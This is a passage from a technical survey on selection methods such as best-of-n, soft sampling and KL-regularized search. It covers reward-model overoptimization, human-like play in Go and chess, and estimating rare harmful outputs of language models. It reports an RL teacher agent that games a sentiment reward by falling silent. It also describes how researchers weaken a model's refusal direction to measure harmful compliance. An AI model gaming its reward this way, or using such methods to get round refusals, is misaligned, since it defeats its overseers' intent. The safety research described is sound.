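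The best choice of n balances the two terms. It leaves a shortfall of about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, whereas the best possible guarantee for any method is about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/2}$. Making the selector's typical error a thousand times smaller would improve the guarantee for best-of-n a hundredfold and the best possible guarantee a thousandfold. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the shortfall from best-of-n is actually this large. They also note that it may be impossible to know how many samples are too many for a particular prompt.

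Best-of-n does better when the largest probability ratio between the target and the imitator is small, not just the average ratio. With a well-chosen n, its guarantee is then close to the best possible.

### A limit that does not depend on n

In best-of-n, a larger n finds more good candidates but also lets the selector's errors do more damage. Huang and colleagues separate these effects in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It multiplies each output's base probability by a weight,

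$$w(y) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\text{score}(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

so outputs that score below the cutoff $\lambda$ never appear, and those above it become more likely the higher they score. The user chooses $\beta$, and the algorithm sets $\lambda$ so that the average weight is 1. To do this, it draws a batch of samples and estimates the cutoff from their scores. It then accepts each sample with a probability proportional to its weight and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns an ordinary sample.

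Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.02. The cutoff is then 0.8, and the weight rises from 0 at the cutoff to 10 for a perfect score. No output becomes more than about ten times as likely, whether the algorithm draws a hundred samples or a million. Its outputs score 0.93 on average. Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ have the same limit of ten and average 0.91 and 0.95, respectively.

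The quantilizer does best here because it gets the highest average score for a given largest ratio. InferenceTimePessimism instead limits the average ratio, which determines how much the selector's mean squared error can matter. With the right $\beta$, its shortfall is at most about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/2}$, the best possible, and drawing more samples never weakens this guarantee. But the right $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which are usually unknown.

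Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school math, competition math, and multiple-choice questions about math and chemistry. They used four small language models and four reward models, and generated 20,000 answers to each question. The table shows results for one of the language models, Phi-3-Mini, with 8,192 samples. Each number is the percentage change in accuracy relative to answering without selection.

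| Reward model | School math, best-of-n | School math, pessimism | Competition math, best-of-n | Competition math, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The choice of reward model mattered far more than the choice of method. With the weakest reward model, Phi-3-Mini was less accurate on school math questions when the highest-scoring of 8,192 samples was selected than without any selection. Accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. InferenceTimePessimism avoided that fall, but many of the other differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

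The comparison in the table also somewhat favors the new algorithm, because the researchers used its best $\beta$ but did not tune n for best-of-n. They suspect that the methods performed similarly because every answer was either right or wrong. If the target policy picks evenly among the correct answers, the average and largest probability ratios are equal, and their theory predicts that best-of-n will then do well. They expect a bigger difference on tasks where the quality of the reasoning also matters.

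### Choosing less strictly

Another way to soften selection is to sometimes pick lower-scoring samples. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, draw n samples and pick one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$. As the temperature $\lambda$ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, and when $\lambda$ is very large, the samples are almost equally likely to be picked.

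With a fixed temperature and more and more samples, soft best-of-n approaches the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For scores between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues prove that its remaining distance from that policy is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)$$

nats. At a temperature of 0.5, 14 samples are enough to bring this below 0.1 nats. At a temperature of 0.1, it takes about 55,000. Strict selection therefore needs many more samples to follow the ideal policy closely.

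Soft selection can limit how often a tail error is selected as n grows. Suppose the shop's selector gives ordinary letters a score of 0.5 and mistakenly gives a perfect score of 1 to a bad letter that the imitator writes once in a thousand samples. With enough samples, ordinary best-of-n sends the bad letter almost every time. Soft selection at a temperature of 0.1 makes each bad draft $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely to be chosen as an ordinary one. The chance of sending a bad letter then levels off at about 13% as n grows.

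But 13% is still 129 times the base rate, and, as with a KL penalty, a large enough false score would remove the protection. In ordinary cases, the same protection sometimes makes the method pass over a letter that really is better.

In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study soft best-of-n with an imperfect reward model. Their measure of the reward model's error depends on how strict the selection is. For very loose selection, it is the mean squared error over ordinary samples. As selection becomes stricter, it approaches the largest squared error on any output, even one that the imitator almost never produces. They find that smoothing reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor.

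### How many samples a reward model can support

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it can only support a limited amount of selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out that limit for a simple model in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in quality is at most

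$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2M)\}}.$$

In this simplest case, every answer is a possible response to every prompt. The dependence on $M$ arises because each comparison involves two answers, so $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ answers. A selector can at most find the best of those, and the best of $2M$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ above the average. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%.

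Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is roughly the logarithm of n, so the number of samples worth drawing grows no faster than the number of comparisons. It may grow more slowly, because the gains they prove achievable stop rising once n is around the square root of the number of comparisons. Beyond this range, drawing more samples gives the selector more chances to make mistakes without improving the information it uses to avoid them.

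The researchers tested the theory on answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an assistant rather than a pure imitator. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained proxies with up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score.

The highest gain rose roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, while a simple logarithm explained 99.0%. The square root's advantage was clearer for the two larger proxies. The trend also held when noise reversed about a third of the comparison labels. But Aouad and colleagues found the best n by looking at gold scores, which a developer choosing n for a new system would not have.

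### The teacher that stopped talking

An experiment by Cohen and colleagues comes closer to testing human-likeness. They had proved that even an ideal imitator still allows inhuman behavior after an unprecedented event, and they wanted to know whether a real model would also make simple, inhuman behavior easy to reach. They used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which only predicts text, and trained an agent by reinforcement learning instead of using best-of-n.

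The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

A standard KL penalty was hard to tune. A low penalty stopped restraining the agent once it had found a high-reward strategy, and a high one kept it from learning much. Cohen and colleagues therefore built an agent that could not exceed a fixed KL divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

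With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. A kind message might have earned a higher score for a single reply, but silent exchanges use so few tokens that many more of them fit into a conversation. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or ensure that every reply was empty. It still used almost all of that budget to make empty replies more likely, with moderate success.

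Most of the KL divergence came at the start of the conversation. After a few empty messages, Mixtral itself gives another empty message a high probability, so the agent can continue the pattern with almost no further divergence. Empty messages therefore didn't become less frequent in longer conversations, even though the same total KL budget meant a smaller divergence per token. They were about as frequent as in shorter conversations with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20.

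Cohen and colleagues had another model, GPT-3.5, compare pairs of conversations. It judged which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable.

| Comparison | First teacher judged better | First teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

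The teacher got worse and simpler as the budget grew. Whether it also became less human-like depends on how often real teachers behave this way. A policy that always does something the base policy does with probability $p$ has a KL divergence of at least $\ln(1/p)$ from the base policy. If fewer than one in 22,000 (about $e^{10}$) real teachers always ignored their student, an agent that did so would be more than 10 nats from them. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you."

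They infer that the agent is probably more than 10 nats from human behavior, even though it is at most 10 nats from Mixtral. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't count silent teachers in any real conversations. Mixtral's training text may also contain transcripts with missing lines, which would look like silence.

Best-of-n can select this behavior only if it samples it. An output with a base probability of $e^{-10}$ takes about 22,000 draws on average, and one with a probability of $e^{-20}$ takes about 485 million.

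Selecting each message separately could make silence easier to reach. Suppose the first four empty messages each have a probability of about 8% and later ones are almost certain, which gives a silent conversation a probability of about $e^{-10}$. Drawing 30 drafts of each message and picking an empty one whenever there was one would produce four empty messages 73% of the time, with only 120 drafts in total. But selection based only on the student's next reply would probably favor a kind message, because the benefit of silence appears only over many exchanges.

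KL divergence is also a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n in ordinary use. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence, both to improve the gold score and to reach the point where the score declined.

### Selecting demonstrations and filtering outputs

Selection can also come before imitation. Carey built his quantilizers by ranking human demonstrations of each simulated task and training imitators on only the top fraction. The quantilizers beat the agents that maximized the flawed scores, but mostly did not beat plain imitation.

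A small $q$ leaves few demonstrations to learn from. The top 1% of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations is about 38 examples, and the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is about four. This may be one reason quantilizers did worse than plain imitation at pinball. Selecting from an imitator's outputs avoids this shortage, because the imitator learns from every demonstration and can produce as many samples as needed.

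A filter selects less strongly than best-of-n because it only has to identify bad outputs, not rank good ones. It can therefore accept far more of the imitator's outputs than a strict quantilizer does. A filter that rejects half of all samples only doubles the probability of each output it accepts.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested a filter on a model that continued stories. The filter used a classifier to reject continuations in which someone might get hurt. With a strict threshold, the share of continuations that contained an injury fell from about 2.4% to about 0.003%, with no significant loss of quality. People trying to fool the classifier with the help of a software tool could still find failures, but extra training against attacks increased the time they needed to find each one from 13 minutes to about 26.

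A developer could filter the samples, then use best-of-n on those that pass. If 0.003% of the passing samples are still bad, best-of-1,000 returns a bad one at most 3% of the time, even if the selector always ranks bad samples first. Without the filter, the same selector would return a bad sample almost every time.

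## Games in which likeness to human play can be measured

Websites and archives hold millions of recorded chess and Go games, so researchers can compare a program's moves with those people made in the same positions. They can train an imitator on these games, add a search for better moves, and measure whether it still plays like a person.

### Counting matching moves

The usual measure is prediction accuracy, the percentage of positions in which the program's highest-rated move is the one the person played. The positions come from human games the program has not seen before. Comparing accuracy with and without search shows whether search makes the program's play more or less human-like.

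Even a perfect imitator would predict human moves with far less than 100% accuracy because, as *Maia-2* (2024) notes, the same player won't always make the same decision in the same position. Suppose players in some position choose move A 60% of the time, move B 30% and move C 10%. A perfect imitator's most probable move is A, so it predicts correctly 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen players would agree only 46% of the time. A program that always plays A matches people more often than they match each other, although no group of players always plays A. High accuracy means that a program's usual move is a common human one, but not that its moves are as varied as people's.

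### AlphaGo and move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe AlphaGo, DeepMind's program and the first to beat a professional player in the full game without a handicap. They began with an imitator, a network trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, up from a previous best of 44.4%. But according to Google's *AlphaGo*, the goal was to beat the best human players, "not just mimic them".

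The researchers improved a copy of the imitator by reinforcement learning, having it play against earlier versions of itself until it won more than 80% of its games against the original. They then had this stronger network play millions of games against itself and used the results to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

AlphaGo runs many simulations, each following one line of play from the current position. At each turn in a simulation, it tries the move with the highest total of estimated value plus a bonus for moves that people are likely to play. At the end of the line, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, and uses this average to update the value of every move along the line. After the simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

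Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give a common formula for the bonus of a move $a$:

$$c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}.$$

Here $P(a)$ is the imitator's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of simulations so far, $N(a)$ is how many of them tried this move, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c$ is 1, the search initially gives every move a 50% chance of winning, and the most popular move, which half of all players choose, wins 55% of the time. Within about ten simulations, the search will try a move that 10% of players choose, but it will take about 250,000 simulations to try one that only one player in 10,000 chooses. Once the search has tried a move, whether it returns to that move depends mainly on how good the move looks.

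The human imitator guided this search better than the stronger network did. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The imitator may therefore have covered more of the moves worth examining.

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game, in which AlphaGo placed a stone in an open area on the fifth line, looked like a mistake to commentators. Google reported that its data gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. Bailey reasons in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the search must have given the move a very high value to overcome such a low probability.

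The move was human-like in the sense that any player could have made it, though perhaps not for the same reason, but it clearly fails the standard of human frequency. If AlphaGo would always play it in that position, the search made it 10,000 times as likely as it was among people. Best-of-100 with the imitator could have returned it at most 1% of the time. David Silver, the AlphaGo paper's first author, said in a documentary that the program "went beyond its human guide", according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025).

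Rarity alone does not make a move inhuman, however. Lee won the fourth game with the help of his move 78, which Google also put at 1 in 10,000. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves. If 200 of them each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, people would play one of these rare moves 2% of the time, or about three times in a game of 150 moves. Most would probably be bad, so move 37 was remarkable for being both rare and good.

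Move 37 is therefore evidence that selection can be very useful, and against the claim that it keeps behavior typical of humans. It is weak evidence about safety. If the value network had badly overrated a rare blunder, the search could have promoted it in the same way, and spectators could not easily have told it from a good move when it was played.

### Search that stays close to human play

Jacob and colleagues wanted programs that play both well and like people. For chess they started with Maia, which McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Existing chess engines predicted human moves poorly, so the Maia researchers trained networks only to imitate people on the website Lichess, one for each band of player ratings. Ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 230 points above an opponent wins about 79% of games between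 them. For Go, Jacob and colleagues trained their own imitator on about 73,000 professional games.

They then added tree search with only 50 simulations per move and varied the constant $c$ in the bonus. A larger $c$ keeps the search closer to the imitator. The search would play just like the imitator if $c$ were infinite, and would play whatever looked best if $c$ were near zero. The table shows the percentage of human moves each program predicted. The number after each Maia model is the rating of the players it imitates.

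| Tie to the imitator | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 57.8 |
| $c = 10$ | 51.2 | 52.7 | 53.6 | 58.1 |
| $c = 5$ | 51.3 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 58.3 |
| $c = 2$ | 50.8 | 52.8 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| $c = 1$ | 49.5 | 51.9 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
| $c = 0.5$ | 47.4 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 57.1 |

A moderate amount of search improved every imitator's predictions, and too much made them worse. A strong tie to the imitator best predicted the weakest players, while a weaker tie worked better for stronger players. A natural explanation is that strong players look several moves ahead, which an imitator does not do well without search, and that search supplies some of this ability. The strongest Maia model is clearly weaker than the players it copies, except in very fast games that leave little time to think.

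Search also made the programs much stronger. At some settings they won more than 90% of games against the plain imitator and still predicted human moves better than it did. These win rates may exaggerate the improvement, because the imitator sampled its moves from its predicted probabilities and so sometimes played a bad one. Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs against people.

They next studied Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players give orders to their armies and fleets at the same time. They used a version without messages between players. Ordinary tree search doesn't work when players move simultaneously, so they developed an algorithm called piKL-Hedge. It repeatedly adjusts each player's policy in response to the others, maximizing the expected score minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from an imitator of human play. Given how the others play, it ends up weighting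 the imitator's actions by $e^{\text{value}/\lambda}$, as in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the scores of all seven players add up to 1, a 0.01 advantage in value multiplies an action's probability relative to another's by only 1.1 with $\lambda = 0.1$, but by about 22,000 with $\lambda = 0.001$.

Each program played as one power against six copies of the imitator, so a score of 14.3% would mean it was no better than the imitator. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the program predicted human orders about as well as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as high, or about 20%. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it predicted human orders less well than the imitator but still did better than search with no tie to the imitator, by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. In a mixed pool of eight programs, it averaged 32.9%, against 31.3% for the best search without a tie and 7.9% for the imitator. Chance could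 explain the small gap between the two search programs.

The Diplomacy searches without a tie are the most direct evidence on whether selection keeps behavior human-like. They considered at most 30 actions per player, all from those the human imitator rated most likely, yet predicted human orders much less accurately than the imitator did. Limiting a search to plausible human actions therefore did not make it choose among them as people do. Two earlier Diplomacy agents trained with reinforcement learning did even worse, predicting only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders.

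These methods also differ in the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. The chess and Go search approximately minimizes the divergence with the imitator first, while piKL-Hedge puts the search first. Suppose the imitator plays a certain move once in 10,000 times, and a search plays it half the time and otherwise copies the imitator. The divergence is only 0.69 nats with the imitator first, but 3.9 nats with the search first. Putting the search first therefore penalizes promoting rare moves far more heavily. Jacob and colleagues found that the order mattered little for their purposes, but they were measuring typical play rather than rare moves.

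Later work has improved the imitators themselves. *Maia-2* uses one model for players of all levels and predicts their moves almost two percentage points more accurately than earlier models. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) claims a 25% improvement over Maia, using a method that explicitly models how people think about a position.

### Playing better than the people it copied

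A program can also surpass its demonstrators without a value network or any other outside score. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained language models on the written moves of Lichess games, without giving them the board or the rules directly. Each model's training data included only games by players below a certain rating. The researchers then varied the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favors its most probable moves. At a temperature of 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged, and near zero it almost always plays the most probable move.

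At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. This could not happen at a temperature of 1, at least in the researchers' simplified theory. If $k$ players contribute equally to the training data and face the same positions, a perfect imitator $\bar f$ plays like a randomly chosen one of them, and its average reward is

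$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i),$$

where $R(f_i)$ is the average reward of player $i$. An average can't be higher than the best player's result.

Sampling moves at low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose weak players find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise make a dozen different mistakes. An imitator that matches how often they choose each move also plays the best move 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most popular move plays it every time. Like choosing text by its probability, this removes scattered errors but makes shared ones more frequent. If 55% of weak players fall into the same trap, the low-temperature model always falls into it.

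The improvement came mainly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of its moves that matched the top choice of Stockfish, a strong chess engine, rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of stronger players, and suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in this way. Similarly, at low temperature, the weakest Maia models seem to outplay the people they imitate, but the strongest does not. Zhang and colleagues stress that their results show only the removal of errors, and are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human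 expert.

Each move in a low-temperature game is one that weak players commonly choose, but the whole game may be far from typical of them. If the model raises the probability of each of 40 moves from 40% to nearly 100%, that sequence of moves becomes about $10^{16}$ times as likely. Best-of-n selection at every step compounds in the same way, though in chess the compounding only produces a better player.

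### What games leave out

The rules of a game exclude most inhuman acts. A typical position has about 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go, and the worst any of them can do is lose the game. AlphaGo's imitator assigns probability only to legal moves. Zhang and colleagues' models can write illegal moves, but a model that fails to produce a legal one in five attempts loses the game. No comparable rules prevent a letter to a customer from doing harm.

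Games also have an exact final score. A value network can misjudge a position, but its developers can check it against the results of as many finished games as they like. A reward model is usually trained only on people's opinions, and strong selection can favor outputs that the model overrates. The success of search in Go therefore doesn't show that equally strong selection would work with a less reliable score.

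Tree search differs from best-of-n, too. Best-of-50 can make a move at most 50 times as likely as it is under the imitator. Tree search has no such limit, because the bonus for an untried move keeps growing until the search tries it. It also examines the opponent's possible replies, whereas best-of-n usually just scores finished outputs. Tree search therefore carries a greater risk of promoting a very rare move, but it is more likely to discover that the move is a mistake.

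Prediction accuracy is also a poor measure of rare errors. Suppose a chess program replaced one move in 1,000 with a move no human would play. Its accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, about the standard error in Jacob and colleagues' measurements. But it would play such a move about once every 25 games, assuming it made 40 moves per game.

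## Estimating how often rare outputs occur

To choose a safe number of samples for best-of-n, a developer needs to know how often the imitator produces bad outputs before selection. Ordinary testing can't measure rates this small. If a bad output has probability $p$, then $N$ independent samples all avoid it with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

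After $N$ samples with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/N$. If the shop reads ten thousand drafts and finds nothing wrong, up to 0.03% of its drafts could still be bad.

Selection can multiply whatever failure rate remains. If the selector ranks bad drafts first, a failure rate of 0.03% makes best-of-100 send a bad letter 3% of the time and best-of-10,000 send one 95% of the time. Finding no bad drafts in $N$ samples therefore gives almost no assurance about best-of-$N$. Suppose the shop wants best-of-1,000 to send a bad letter at most once in a million decisions, whatever the selector. The failure rate per draft must then be below one in a billion. Establishing that takes three billion drafts with no failures, which would take a person 95 years to check at one draft per second.

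The shop could save most of that work by running best-of-1,000 and reading only the winners. Three million clean winners would establish the same limit for that one selector. But the shop would still have to generate three billion drafts, and the result wouldn't apply to a different selector or a larger n.

### Rare prompts and rare answers

A bad output can be rare because few prompts lead to it, or because each prompt leads to it only occasionally. Selection has very different effects in the two cases.

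Suppose one in a million of the shop's letters is rash. If every customer's message has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a rash reply, best-of-1,000 can raise the overall rate to about one in a thousand. If instead one message in a million has some peculiar wording that always gets a rash reply, the overall rate stays at one in a million, because every draft for that message is rash and every draft for any other message is fine.

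So the average rate over many prompts gives only an upper limit on the effect of selection. If $p(x)$ is the chance of a bad answer to prompt $x$, the rate after best-of-n is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[1-(1-p(x))^n\right] \le n\,\mathbb{E}_x[p(x)],$$

and it can be far lower when a few prompts account for most of the bad answers. Studies that estimate rare outputs differ in whether they vary the prompt, the answer or both, and only those that vary the answer bear directly on best-of-n.

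### Making the rare event common

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate a small probability without waiting for the event to happen. It draws samples from an altered distribution in which the event is common, then gives each sample a weight that corrects for the alteration. If $P$ is the original distribution, $Q$ the altered one and $B$ the set of bad outputs, then

$$P(B) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\!\left[\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,\mathbf{1}[y \in B]\right],$$

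where $\mathbf{1}[y \in B]$ is 1 for a bad output and 0 for any other.

Suppose the imitator writes a rash letter once in a million drafts, and an altered imitator writes one 10% of the time. Each rash draft from the altered imitator then gets a weight of 1/100,000, the ratio of the two rates. About 100 of its first 1,000 drafts will be rash, and their weights will add up to 0.001. Dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of one in a million. The original imitator would have to write about 100 million drafts to produce 100 rash letters.

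The estimate can miss bad outputs that the altered distribution rarely or never produces. For example, if the altered imitator promised free lamps but almost never promised free chandeliers, the estimate would usually leave out the chandeliers, and you couldn't tell from the results that they were missing.

### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods where they could find the true rates by brute force. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, trained only to predict web text and code. The prompts were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as English words in random order. For each prompt, the model returned its most probable next token. The rare event was the model returning a particular target token, which happened for between one in a billion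 and one in 100,000 prompts.

Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution to find the true rates, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. In so few runs, plain sampling would almost never produce the target token.

Two of the methods used importance sampling on the prompts. One adjusted each token's frequency separately at each position, according to how much the token raised the target's score. The other took a random walk through possible prompts, replacing one token at a time and favoring changes that raised the target's score.

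Two other methods extrapolate from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of searching for prompts. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation from an ordinary run into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. From 65,536 runs, it can make about 4.3 billion artificial activations and count how many would produce the target token. This works if the two parts are independent.

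Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat the normal distribution, and the normal distribution was barely better than guessing the same rate for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, searching position by position worked better on the smaller models and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, perhaps because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

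Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth pursuing, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a prompt that causes the output. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but one can easily estimate that code's probability by treating the codes as random.

### Which mistakes cost more

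Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated Wu and Hilton's comparison on the same models and range of probabilities, and importance sampling no longer performed best. For the rarest tokens, it often found no prompt that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined at zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates. A developer who doesn't know the true rates can't make this adjustment. Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates with a measure that stays finite at zero.

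They also introduced a method based on splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It starts with a population of activations and keeps those closest to producing the target token. It then replaces the others with altered copies of the survivors, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each round. If a tenth survives each round and reaching the target takes nine rounds, the estimate is $0.1^9$, or one in a billion.

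When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more than overestimates, QLD did better than splitting because QLD tends to overestimate.

A developer choosing n should probably prefer QLD's kind of mistake. If the estimated failure rate is ten times too high, the developer draws a tenth as many samples as would be safe and loses a little quality. If the estimate is ten times too low, selection can produce ten times as many failures as planned. An estimate of zero is worst, since it seems to allow any n.

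The rankings are least certain for the rarest tokens. For a token that occurs once in a billion prompts, a sample of 4.3 billion prompts contains only about four occurrences, so the estimate of the true rate has a standard error of about 48%. Splitting and QLD also use artificial activations, some of which may not correspond to any possible prompt.

These experiments show that estimating a small probability is hard even for a tiny model and a single token. The models always gave their single most probable answer, so the experiments don't measure how much selection could raise the probability of a rare output.

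### Rare answers to a fixed request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, kept the request fixed and estimated how often a model's random answers to it are harmful. Best-of-n can multiply this probability by up to n. They gave 313 harmful requests, with no special wording to get around refusals, to five open models trained to follow instructions and refuse such requests. Such a model may refuse a request almost every time and still comply once in thousands of samples.

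To make harmful answers common enough to count, the researchers made a less safe version of each model:

1. They compared the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gives a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing, and partly removing it makes the model comply more often.
2. They kept the altered model close to the original, because a large mismatch makes the weights vary wildly. They could mix the two models' probabilities at each token, or have the altered model write the opening and the original finish the answer.
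3. They used a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to alter the model and how much of the original to mix in.
4. They drew answers from the altered model, had another model judge which were harmful, and weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its original probability to its altered one.

These estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain a harmful answer only 5% of the time.

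The comparison covers only fairly high rates. The brute-force estimates used 10,000 samples per request, and Angell and colleagues left out requests for which none of these was harmful. Some of their estimates are far too low for 10,000 samples to confirm. For example, they estimated a five-in-a-trillion chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender.

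That request also shows that a limit on n that is safe for one wording may not be safe for another. Another model reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the target, and for one rewording of this request the estimate rose to 0.15%. If both estimates are right, best-of-1,000 could return a harmful answer at most five times in a billion for the original wording, but up to 78% of the time for the new one.

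The researchers therefore tried to predict the risk for requests they hadn't tested. They divided 7,725 reworded requests at random, using 30% to make the predictions and 70% to check them. If a fraction $f$ of the first group has a harm probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of $m$ new requests exceeds it is

$$1-(1-f)^m.$$

With $f = 1\%$ and 100 new requests, this is 63%. The predictions matched the second group's results well. But the 7,725 requests came from only 309 originals. If the researchers split the rewordings individually between the two groups, as their description suggests, most of the "new" requests closely resembled requests in the first group. Requests on unfamiliar subjects would be a harder test.

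A more basic obstacle to using this method on tail errors is that making the less safe model requires examples of the behavior, or at least of requests that invite it, and a judge that can recognize it. Neither is available for an error that nobody has thought of.

### Rewriting an answer step by step

The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) requires only a number that measures how unusual an answer is. The researchers use a readability formula to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained to write simple children's stories, writes a passage that is very hard to read.

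If $\phi(y)$ is the measure for answer $y$, they sample from the tilted distribution

$$P_\lambda(y) \propto e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}\,P(y).$$

A negative $\lambda$ makes answers with a high $\phi$ more likely, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the original model. The resulting distribution has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with $-\lambda\phi$ in place of the score divided by $\beta$.

Nobody can sample from the tilted distribution directly, so the procedure starts with an ordinary story and revises it repeatedly. Each time, it cuts the story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that makes the stories follow the tilted distribution in the long run. Running this at several values of $\lambda$ gives stories ranging from typical to extremely unusual. The procedure then combines the samples and weights each story to recover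 its probability under the original model.

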